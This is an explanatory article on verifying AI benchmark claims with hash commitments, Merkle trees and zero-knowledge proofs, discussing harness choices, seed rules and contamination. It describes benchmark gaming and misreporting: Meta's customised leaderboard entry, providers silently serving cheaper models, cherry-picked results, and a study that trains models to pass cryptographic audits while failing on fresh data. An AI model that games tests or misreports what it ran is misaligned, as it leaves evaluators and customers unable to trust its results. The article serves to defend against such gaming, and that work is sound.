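# Cryptographic proofs of AI model performance without revealing the weights

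## Why benchmark claims rest on trust, and what cryptography offers

A cryptographic proof of model performance is a file that an AI developer publishes alongside a claim about a model, such as a test score. It lets an outsider check the claim by calculation without seeing the model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides the field by what is being proved: how a model was trained, how well it scores on a test set, or whether a single answer came from it. A benchmark score belongs to the second category, though in practice its proof consists mostly of many proofs about single answers, followed by a count of the correct ones.

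### What an outsider cannot check

A language model consists of its weights, a very large collection of numbers adjusted during training, and a comparatively short program that combines them with an input. Running the trained model on an input is called inference. The model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of one, and writes its answer one token at a time. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone with enough hardware can repeat a test. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access through an API, a connection over which customers send text and get text back.

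A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score depends on the harness as well as the model's weights. The harness is the software that supplies the prompts, tools and memory handling and sets the number of attempts. Changing the scoring rule alone can also change the result. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". This raised the index of Meta's Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43 with no change to the model, and that of its sister model Maverick by one point.

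A published score is a claim about particular weights in a particular harness, on stated tasks, under a stated rule. If the model has a public API, an outsider can rerun the tasks, at some expense. If the developer has not released the model or uses it only internally, nobody outside can rerun them, and *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) concludes that outsiders must take such scores at face value.

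API access does not let customers verify a benchmark claim either, because they cannot see which model is running. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proofs of API answers, lists ways a provider could save money: send requests to a smaller model when demand is high, store the weights at lower numerical precision, allow less reasoning, or return a cached answer to a similar question. If the provider does this for only a small share of requests, customers cannot detect it from the text alone. A signed statement from the provider does not solve the problem, because customers would still have to trust the provider. Independent evaluators can test a model carefully and still not know whether customers get that model. Proving which version is running drew considerable attention at a 2026 workshop, whose report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes the task as tractable with current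 methods and commercially useful.

### The Llama 4 Maverick entry

On 5 April 2025, Meta released the 400 billion weights, also called parameters, of its model Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena. On this public leaderboard, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The same sentence of the announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the model Meta offered for download. The experimental version ranked second. LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder.

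LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, in which the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and announced a change to its rules.

The rules of the time did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the entry's name, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes despite its headline. Score differences on the leaderboard are often marginal, so a fall of thirty places overstates the gap in quality. Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test questions. But Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that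 "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta variants on the leaderboard in the lead-up to the release. They also found no guarantee that a leaderboard entry matches the model behind the public API. Several of them work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

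LMArena settled the dispute by downloading the released weights, running them and comparing the results. If Maverick had been a closed model, only Meta could have supplied the second model for the comparison, and nobody outside the company could have told whether it was the one on sale. A proof could have solved this problem by showing that particular weights produced the answers. It could not have verified the votes, which people cast on LMArena's site.

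### Commitments and Merkle trees

Before anyone can prove that an answer came from particular weights, they need a way to identify those weights without showing them. Cryptographers do this with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The common function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba. For "Hello", with a capital, the string begins 185f8db3, and the rest differs just as much. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its string, or to find two different files with the same string.

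A hash can therefore serve as a sealed envelope. Suppose a forecaster wants to show in December that she predicted an election's winner in June. In June she puts a long random string, called a salt, in front of the winner's name and publishes the hash of the two together. In December she reveals the name and the salt. Without the salt, a reader could hash every candidate's name and see which one matched. The salted hash is a commitment, which means that it is both hiding (nobody can test guesses without the salt) and binding (she cannot find another name and salt that give the same hash).

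A weight commitment applies this to a model. If Meta had published one with its leaderboard entry and another with its download, in a form that always gives the same weights the same value, the two values would have differed and anyone could have seen the mismatch on the first day. The values would not have shown how much the models differed, because changing one weight alters the hash as completely as changing all of them. Matching values would have shown that Meta had committed to the same weights twice, but not that those weights produced the answers on the leaderboard.

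A plain hash has a practical drawback as well. To check any one part of a file against it, a verifier needs the entire file, which for a large model runs to hundreds of gigabytes. A Merkle tree removes this difficulty by hashing in stages. Take weights in four blocks, W₁ to W₄, write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end:

h₁ = H(W₁), h₂ = H(W₂), h₃ = H(W₃), h₄ = H(W₄)

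h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

The developer publishes only the root. To show later that W₃ was in the third place, the developer hands over W₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes W₃ to get h₃, then joins h₃ with h₄ and hashes them to get h₃₄. Finally, the verifier joins h₁₂ with h₃₄, hashes the result and compares it with the published root. A false W₃ would lead to a different root. The developer supplies one extra hash for each level above the leaves, so a tree needs two for four blocks, twenty for a million, and 39 if each of Maverick's 400 billion weights has its own leaf. At 32 bytes each, those 39 hashes take up about 1.2 kilobytes.

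Salts matter even more here than in the election example. A weight in a four-bit number format can take only sixteen values, so anyone who received the unsalted hash of a single weight could recover it in at most sixteen tries. Song uses a salted tree for the intermediate results of a model's computation. Each leaf also contains its own address in the tree, which prevents a prover from presenting a value from one place as if it came from another.

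Opening a leaf of a Merkle tree still reveals its contents, so the tree alone is not enough for a developer who wants to reveal no weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

The other half is a method by which one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A traditional example uses a colour-blind verifier and two balls that are identical except that one is red and one is green. The prover claims that the balls differ in colour. The verifier takes one in each hand, puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The prover then has to say whether he swapped them. If the balls really differ, she is right every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is one in 1,048,576. After twenty correct answers, the verifier is convinced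 that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

Three properties make this a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. Soundness means that a false statement passes only with negligible probability. With the balls, the verifier can make that probability as small as he likes by adding rounds. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. More precisely, he could have written, without the prover's help, a record of the exchange that looks just like the real one. With the balls, he could do this because he knows his own coin tosses and can fill in the correct replies himself.

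For a model, the developer is the prover and the statement is about arithmetic. Peng and colleagues write it as f_θ(x) − ŷ = 0, where x is the input, ŷ the answer, θ the weights and f_θ the model that runs on them. The verifier sees x and ŷ, while θ remains with the prover as the "witness", the secret that makes the statement true. By itself this proves very little, because for almost any answer there are some weights that produce it, and a prover could pick fresh ones for each question. The commitment closes that door. With c for the published commitment and r for its salt, the full statement is that the prover knows θ and r such that

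H(r ‖ θ) = c and f_θ(x) = ŷ.

If every answer in a benchmark run comes with a proof against the same commitment c, the same weights produced them all. Using different models for different benchmarks, as LeCun described, would require different commitments, and anyone could see that they differed.

Most work on proofs about models aims to produce a zkSNARK, or zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. Succinct means that the proof is short and that checking it takes far less work than the computation it covers. Non-interactive means that the verifier doesn't have to send the prover anything. A hash of the prover's own earlier messages replaces the verifier's random challenges, so one file can convince any number of people at any later date. An argument is sound only against provers with a feasible amount of computing power, and the hash's security has the same limit. "Of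 knowledge" means that the prover must actually hold the witness, which here includes the weights, and not just show that suitable weights exist.

Checking a proof takes little computation, but producing one takes much more than running the model, so the technique began with small networks. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2021), in *zkCNN*, showed how the owner of an image classifier could prove its predictions and accuracy. Weng (2022), in *pvCNN*, handled test data that are also private and come from several testers. Later that year Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, presented what they describe as the first non-interactive method at the scale of ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs. Proofs of accuracy therefore already existed in 2024, when South and colleagues built evaluation proofs for almost any standard type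 of model, including small language models. The jump in size came in 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype that its builders tested on the full 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) dates the publication to 2 November.

### Four routes to a proof

Computational overhead is the main reason zero-knowledge proofs have competitors. Peng and colleagues rate this overhead as moderate to high for zero-knowledge proofs and low for trusted hardware. The alternatives save computation but require the verifier to trust something additional.

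- With a zero-knowledge proof of the whole computation, the verifier has to trust the mathematical assumptions behind the cryptography and the program that checks the proof, but not the developer or any third party.
- With a spot check, in which the prover commits to a record of the computation and then opens or proves only a random part of it, the verifier has to trust that the prover could not foresee the selection and that whatever escapes a sample is too small to matter. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, take this route.
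- With trusted hardware, a processor with a sealed area that its operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter, the verifier has to trust the chip's maker: its signing keys, its firmware and, as Song adds, the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from such things as timing or power use.
- With a proof about training, which concerns where the weights came from and not how they perform, the verifier has to trust that the data under the developer's commitment are what the developer says they are, on top of whatever the cryptography or re-running behind the proof requires.

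## Deciding exactly what to prove

All four routes need a precise claim, and "our model scores 62%" is not precise enough, because the choice of questions, prompts, number of tries and marking scheme can each change the score. A proof covers only what its statement specifies, so if the statement leaves one of these choices open, the developer can make it after seeing the results and still produce a valid proof.

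### From a score to a statement

A statement about one answer needs only the commitment c, the question and the answer. A score needs more parts. Let F stand for everything that turns weights and a question into an answer: the architecture (the layout of the network that the weights fill), the harness, and the decoding rule, which picks each token from the probabilities that the model computes. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the test items, k the number of attempts allowed at each, and sᵢⱼ the seed for attempt j at item i, meaning the number from which the computer derives its random choices. The grader G gives an answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The developer then claims to know weights θ and a salt r such that

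H(r ‖ θ) = c and (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ G(xᵢ, F(θ, xᵢ, sᵢⱼ)) = 0.62.

Taking the maximum over j means an item earns credit if any of its k attempts succeeds. Only θ and r have to stay secret, so the developer can publish everything else, or at least a commitment to it.

The commitment fixes the model's weights but not the computation that uses them. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for proving language-model answers that also publishes a hash of every constant outside the weights, including lookup tables that stand in for functions such as the exponential. The verifier has to get both the commitment and the hash from a public registry, because a server that supplied them could change the computation by choosing its own tables while keeping the same weight commitment. Sable, like FlashProve, works on a copy of the model converted from floating-point numbers to integers so that its arithmetic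 is exact. A proved score therefore applies to the copy, and the developer has to report separately how closely the copy matches the original.

The claim must include the weight commitment because weights can change between a test and a release. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning benchmarks, found that the final version of OpenAI's o3 did worse than the preview it had tested earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

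### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

The foundation's current benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules by trying moves. In September 2026 the foundation published results for OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on the same day. The best score was 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also varies the reasoning effort, a setting for how much working the model generates before it answers, and gives the cost of each run:

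| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost in thousands of dollars, Standard | Cost in thousands of dollars, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarizes long histories (compaction). OpenAI had argued for both features two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once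 the history passed 175,000 characters. With both features on, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later also showed a large gain.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it, so neither score is the "real" one. But scores can mislead when they are reported without their harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including through the outlet's own launch coverage, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6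 Sol scored 7.8%.

A provable claim therefore has to identify the harness by a hash of its code and settings rather than by name. The settings include the reasoning effort, which changed Astra's score from 17.5% to 62.7% within the Standard harness. A reader could not assume that more reasoning raises the score, since Astra did better there with no reasoning than with a little.

The Provider Adapter also creates a problem that the Standard harness avoids, because the model's input at the next move includes hidden reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. Solberg requires that the client receive every token of the input, including any instructions the provider places before the client's text. If the beginning is hidden, the proof is of a different statement, since the hidden text could contain the solution. A developer that wanted to keep the reasoning private would have to commit to it as well,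 and prove that the same weights had generated it.

Tools raise a similar problem. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of model and tools, but a proof of the model's computation does not cover what those programs computed. The verifier would have to rerun the programs or trust whoever ran them.

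### Items, attempts and marking

The choice of test items changes the score even when everything else stays the same. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, while OpenAI quotes 7.8% as its benchmark result. A prover that can select its own items can inflate its score. If a model answers 62 of 100 questions correctly and the developer quietly leaves out 20 of the failures, the score becomes 62 out of 80, or 77.5%, and every remaining answer still has a valid proof.

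The statement therefore has to fix the complete list, such as by its Merkle root, and count any item without a proof as wrong. An honest prover can also have items counted as wrong under this rule. For example, Sable's integer version has no defined output when an intermediate value leaves its permitted range, so the prover has to abort.

South and colleagues suggest that a company or regulator could keep a benchmark private and publish only its hash, which would let outsiders confirm that two models were tested on the same questions. They add that a score on an unknown test means nothing by itself, so someone trustworthy has to vouch for the test. Whether a model was trained on the questions is a separate issue that depends on when the developer fixed the weights.

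The number of attempts can be worth as much as a new model. Willison reports a score for Astra of 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, where the model has to work out how compiled programs function. If a model solves each task with probability p and its attempts are independent, it solves a task at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For k = 4, a p of 0.7 gives 99.2%. When some tasks are harder than others, the average single-attempt success rate must be higher to give the same result. So if attempts are independent, a score of 99.2% within four attempts is compatible with a single-attempt rate anywhere from about 70% to 99.2%.

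The code that grades multiple-choice answers can be a few lines long, though the case of Llama 4 Scout showed how much one line can matter. If another language model grades the answers, its weights, prompt and seed need the same treatment as those of the model under test, or the developer can look for a lenient judge.

The formula that combines the marks matters too. ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency by comparing the number of moves a player needs with a human baseline, so Astra's score of 62.7% does not mean that it finished 62.7% of the games. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%, although ARC Prize says people can solve every game.

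### The seed rule

Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. A model with an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right will score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of five points. If the developer runs the whole test 20 times and publishes the best run, the expected score is about 59%. If the developer can pick the best of ten seeds separately for each question, the expected score is 99.9%. Every published answer would still pass a proof of inference, because it came from the committed weights.

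Sable closes this gap by taking the seed out of the prover's hands. Its statement has five parts: the weight commitment, the decoding policy, the prompt, the answer, and a nonce, which is a 256-bit number that the client picks for this request. The policy sets the temperature (how strongly the choice favours the likeliest tokens), the maximum length of the answer, and the tokens that end it. The seed is

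SHA-256("seed" ‖ nonce ‖ weight commitment ‖ SHA-256(prompt) ‖ policy).

Once the client has sent the nonce, the prover can no longer choose any of these inputs. For the t-th token, the prover hashes the seed together with t and treats 30 bits of the result as a fraction between 0 and 1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a whole-number weight. The prover multiplies the fraction by the sum of these weights, rounds down, and picks the token at which the running total of the weights first exceeds this number. Suppose three tokens have weights 5, 3 and 2, and the fraction is 0.61. The product is 6.1, which rounds down to 6. The running totals are 5, 8 and 10, so the prover has to choose the token with weight 3, and the proof fails for either of the others. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so the nonce has no effect.

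Solberg also makes the stopping rule part of the statement. An answer has to end at a stop token or at the maximum length. Without this rule, any prefix of a valid answer would also be valid. If a model answering a benchmark question wrote "A" and then changed its answer to "B", a developer who knew that A was right could cut the answer off after "A" and have it marked correct.

According to Solberg, FlashProve proves a looser statement. By default, each proof covers a single token, the most likely one given the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a weaker condition than being the most likely. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a truncated reply passes as a shorter one. Solberg is describing a rival system, but the differences show that two proofs of "the model's answer" can guarantee different things.

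The seed rule also has a loophole, which Solberg acknowledges. A server can refuse to answer until a fresh nonce gives it a favorable seed. Clients can count refusals, or release a nonce only after the server has committed to answering. For a benchmark, counting unanswered items as wrong reduces the incentive to refuse, but the developer could still abandon a bad run and start another, so the claim should also state the number of runs. The harness must also be final before the nonce arrives. Otherwise, the developer could keep making small changes, such as adding a space to the prompt, and each would produce a new seed and another chance of a lucky run.

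A developer that publishes a score publicly has no particular client to pick the nonce, so an evaluator or a public source of random numbers would have to supply it. Sable can prove a sequence of 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in about a minute and a half, but it is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg intends the current version for models whose weights are already public. But the seed depends only on public values, so a system that hides the weights could use the same rule.

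### The 2024 design for evaluation proofs

South and colleagues were the first to work out every step from proofs of single answers to a certified score for almost any kind of model. Their software converts a model into a circuit, a list of arithmetic constraints that a correct computation must satisfy, and produces a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else. The developer runs the model on the test set as usual, then makes one zkSNARK for each answer. Each proof includes the hash of the weights. The developer then packages the proofs into what the paper calls a verifiable evaluation attestation.

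The developer can package the proofs in three ways. The first is to put all the proofs and answers into one file, so that anyone can check them and compute the score. This takes little computation, and it lets outsiders study results that the developer did not advertise, such as whether a face recogniser does worse on some groups of people. However, competitors could use the answers to train a copy of the model. The second is to add a proof that all the individual proofs are valid, which takes more computation and still reveals the answers. The third and most private is a custom proof that checks the answers, counts the correct ones and reveals only the score, but somebody has to audit the code that does the counting.

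Grading is harder to keep private when the answers are programs. With the open bundle, an inspector can run the code the model wrote. To keep the code secret, the developer would have to prove both that the model generated the code's tokens in the right order and that the program ran correctly and gave the stated output.

The design also lets customers check that the model they pay for is the one that was scored. A customer who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that the answer came from weights with the same hash as those in the attestation. The provider can answer immediately and prove later, because the slow step of generating the proof requires only a record of the inference.

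In experiments that are now dated, South and colleagues proved outputs of simple statistical models, image classifiers, an image generator and two small language models. Each proof for an image classifier with 19,800 weights took 3.1 seconds. The largest computation was nanoGPT, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with 250,000 weights. Proving a single token took 2,781 seconds, about 46 minutes, and needed a proving key of 219 gigabytes, while checking the proof took 2.7 seconds. At that rate, a 100-token answer would need 77 hours of computing, though several machines could share the work because the developer generates the text before proving any of it. South and colleagues called the system "extremely slow" and did not consider it usable for frontier models. In 2026, FlashProve was tested on a model with 1.6 million times as many weights as that nanoGPT.

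Their framing of the claim has lasted better than their timings. A later system can replace the slow proof of each answer but keep the single hash of the weights across all answers, the public verification key, and the choice of how much of the results to reveal.

### What the statement leaves out about the model

A valid proof establishes that some committed weights, in the declared architecture, give these answers. It does not show how large the model effectively is or how much computation the provider used, as *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) points out. This does not affect a test score, because if a small network inside a large one gets 62% of the questions right, so does the model. But when a customer pays more for a larger model, or a rule applies only to models above a certain size, establishing the model's effective size requires separate evidence.

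### Results that check themselves

Some achievements need no proof about the model, because anyone can check the result directly. If a developer says that its model has found the factors of a large number, a sceptic can multiply them. Mathematical proofs were long a poor fit for this approach because checking a difficult one could take specialists months, but proof assistants now automate the checking. In a language such as Lean, the author writes out every logical step, and a small program confirms that each follows from the earlier ones.

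In August 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude to write the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof on paper in 1995. Anthropic says dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days and produced about six billion tokens. The proof has 13 million lines. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, it contains 29,511 theorems, relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and passed two independent checking programs.

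One of these programs, the comparator, confirmed that the final theorem matches the one stated in Lean's main mathematical library. This is the mathematical counterpart of fixing the benchmark statement. Without this check, an author could define "positive whole number" in some unusual way and prove something trivial under a famous name. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem at Imperial College London, compiled the code and ran the comparator. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reports that it "checks out", although compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling the whole library, on a machine with 96 cores. He also writes that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from the result, because they already believed it, but he is interested that a machine could do the translation.

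Readers cannot check that part from the Lean file, which would look the same if a different model or a large group of mathematicians had written it. Anthropic describes the model only as an internal one "roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1", its commercial model. It says that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line goal, and gave occasional advice, such as which theorem to prioritize. But 106 of the files adapt earlier human work, which Anthropic credits. It also says that several early attempts failed but contributed about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding automatically generated text. All of this, including the figure of 11 days, is Anthropic's own account. The company did not publish the cost, and Buzzard, whose own project has £1 million for five years, wonders whether Anthropic spent more.

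A proof of inference would show which committed weights produced the file, but a grader would still have to check whether the file is correct. A developer could in principle provide both the proof and the check, with Lean as the grader.

### Counting the failures

A correct result also doesn't show how many times the model failed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it described as "a selection" of results on long-standing problems. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of the ten but did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without success. Ten correct proofs from ten attempts would be much stronger evidence of the model's ability than ten from ten thousand, but Lean accepts the ten proofs in either case.

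OpenAI gave a partial answer with its next release. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results, and disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems. These figures don't give a success rate. A family can contain several results, and OpenAI published only the manuscripts it judged significant enough, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports. The same article says that OpenAI has neither named the model nor published the prompts.

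Only about 42% of the release's main results had a Lean version, which a computer can check, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Readers still need a specialist to check the results without a Lean version, and OpenAI warned that some of these could contain mistakes.

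OpenAI's account of the human contribution to its 722 AI-generated math manuscripts is fairly specific. Most results came from one fixed procedure that used, on average, as much computation as three hours of reasoning in ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions, one of which people edited for readability. Outsiders cannot check any of this without the model. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, and the group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computation behind such results. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), the group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that the scientific community cannot use.

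If outsiders choose the problems, they can count the failures themselves. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that research mathematicians had set in their own fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents the attempts. Because the list was public, any problem without a correct solution counted as a failure. The marking was the weak point, because the solutions were ordinary written arguments that experts had to read. A fixed list of outside problems stated in Lean would let outsiders count the failures and check the proofs by computer, but they would still have to trust the developer about which model was used.

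### Sealed findings

Some results would do harm if a developer published them immediately. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave technical details for only some of them. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed on the day of the announcement, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, so a full list would have helped attackers.

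Anthropic instead published commitments to some of its undisclosed findings, using hashes made with SHA-3, another standard hash function. Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to replace the hashes with links to the underlying documents. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish the report describing it, and, as with the election forecaster's prediction, anyone can hash the document to check that the company had it in April.

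Until the company reveals the report, the hash shows almost nothing, since a hash of a worthless report looks like any other. Revealing the report shows that it existed when the hash was published and lets experts test whether the flaw was real, but it doesn't show whether Claude or an employee found the flaw. The company could also reveal only the reports that turned out to be right, just as a forecaster could publish a sealed prediction for every candidate and later open only the winner's. Readers can guard against this by counting how many hashes the company published, how many of the reports it has revealed, and how many of those described real flaws.

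## Fixing the model before the test is chosen

A score can be worthless even if the claim is exact down to the seed and the proof is flawless, because the developer may have trained the committed model on the test answers. The proof cannot reveal this, since it would be equally valid whether the model had memorised the test or could solve it.

South and colleagues demonstrated their evaluation proofs on public datasets, which any developer can download before training. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) measured how far a dishonest developer could exploit this. Without breaking the cryptography, they engineered the training data to produce a model that passes a cryptographic audit with over 99% accuracy on a dataset known in advance but scores below 30% on fresh samples from the same source. Six of the nine published certification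 schemes they reviewed were at least partly open to the attack.

### Trained on the answers

Contamination, the presence of test items in training data, usually needs no such effort, because benchmarks are posted on the web, where developers gather training text. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects whose human-written fixes are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which the company's GPT-5 had fifteen turns per problem to elicit remembered details from GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the original fix, or word-for-word details of the problem text, for some of the problems. When given only a problem's identification number, Gemini wrote out the fix with its line numbers.

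The benchmark also had faulty tasks, which made contamination a bigger advantage. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an older OpenAI model had not solved consistently and found material faults in 59.4% of them. Most of the faults were tests that required something the task description did not mention. A capable model may fail such a test unless it remembers the fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it recalled from the project's release notes a parameter that the tests required but the task did not explicitly ask for. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. It later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

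*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) has more direct evidence from base models, which have had general training but not the later training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a typo in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%.

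When the researchers scored every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and ERNIE dropped from first to last among the four models tested. DeepSeek's average fell by 1.5 points. The adjusted scores do not measure true ability either, because a model might have solved some leaked items without having seen them, and items that it learned but did not recite still count in full.

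Contamination matters less for ranking models than for measuring one model's score. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared the results of 47 public models on original and reworded questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. But these were older models, from the generation of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and none of their developers had a known reason to cheat. Xiao and Cheng also added a model deliberately trained on the test questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and it fell 17 places on the reworded version. A proof usually concerns one developer's absolute score, and the verifier wants it because that developer might cheat.

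### Commit first, draw afterwards

The remedy is to fix the model before anyone chooses the questions.

1. The developer and an evaluator agree on the harness, the grader, the number of questions and attempts, and the source of the questions.
2. The developer publishes the weight commitment with a timestamp.
3. The evaluator draws questions that the developer has not seen.
4. The developer runs the committed model on them.
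5. The developer proves each answer against the commitment.
6. The evaluator checks the proofs and grades the answers.

After step 2, the developer can still train a new model on the questions, but its answers will not match the commitment. Luck and colleagues prove that this kind of ordering of steps works in general. If the test data are independent of both the model and its training data, a model that passes the audit also has the certified property on new data from the same source, up to a small error the auditor can calculate. The developer could instead prove that its training data never contained the test items, but this is harder because the developer also chooses which data to commit to.

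A dated receipt from the evaluator is a sufficient timestamp between the two parties. Outsiders who trust neither party need a record that neither could have altered later, such as a public log that many people hold copies of. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a blockchain to enforce the order of steps in an evaluation, though its pilot used only a few questions. The test questions must also depend on something that did not exist until after the timestamp, such as a random draw.

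Drawing test questions at random does not ensure that they are new to the model. If 10,000 questions are public and the developer has trained on all of them, any 500 drawn from them are contaminated. The questions have to come from a sealed pool, from a program that generates new ones from random numbers, or from people who write them after the commitment.

A developer can raise a model's score even on fresh questions by training it on thousands of home-made questions in the same style. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this benchmaxxing and tests for it by changing the tasks. On 89 programming tasks, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the originals but 68.0% after a change to the requirements or the starting code. Part of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder.

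### A draw that neither side controls

If the evaluator draws the questions alone, the developer may suspect it of picking the hardest ones, and if the developer has any say, everyone else will suspect it of picking the easiest. The two can instead draw the questions jointly, using the same kind of commitment that sealed the forecaster's prediction.

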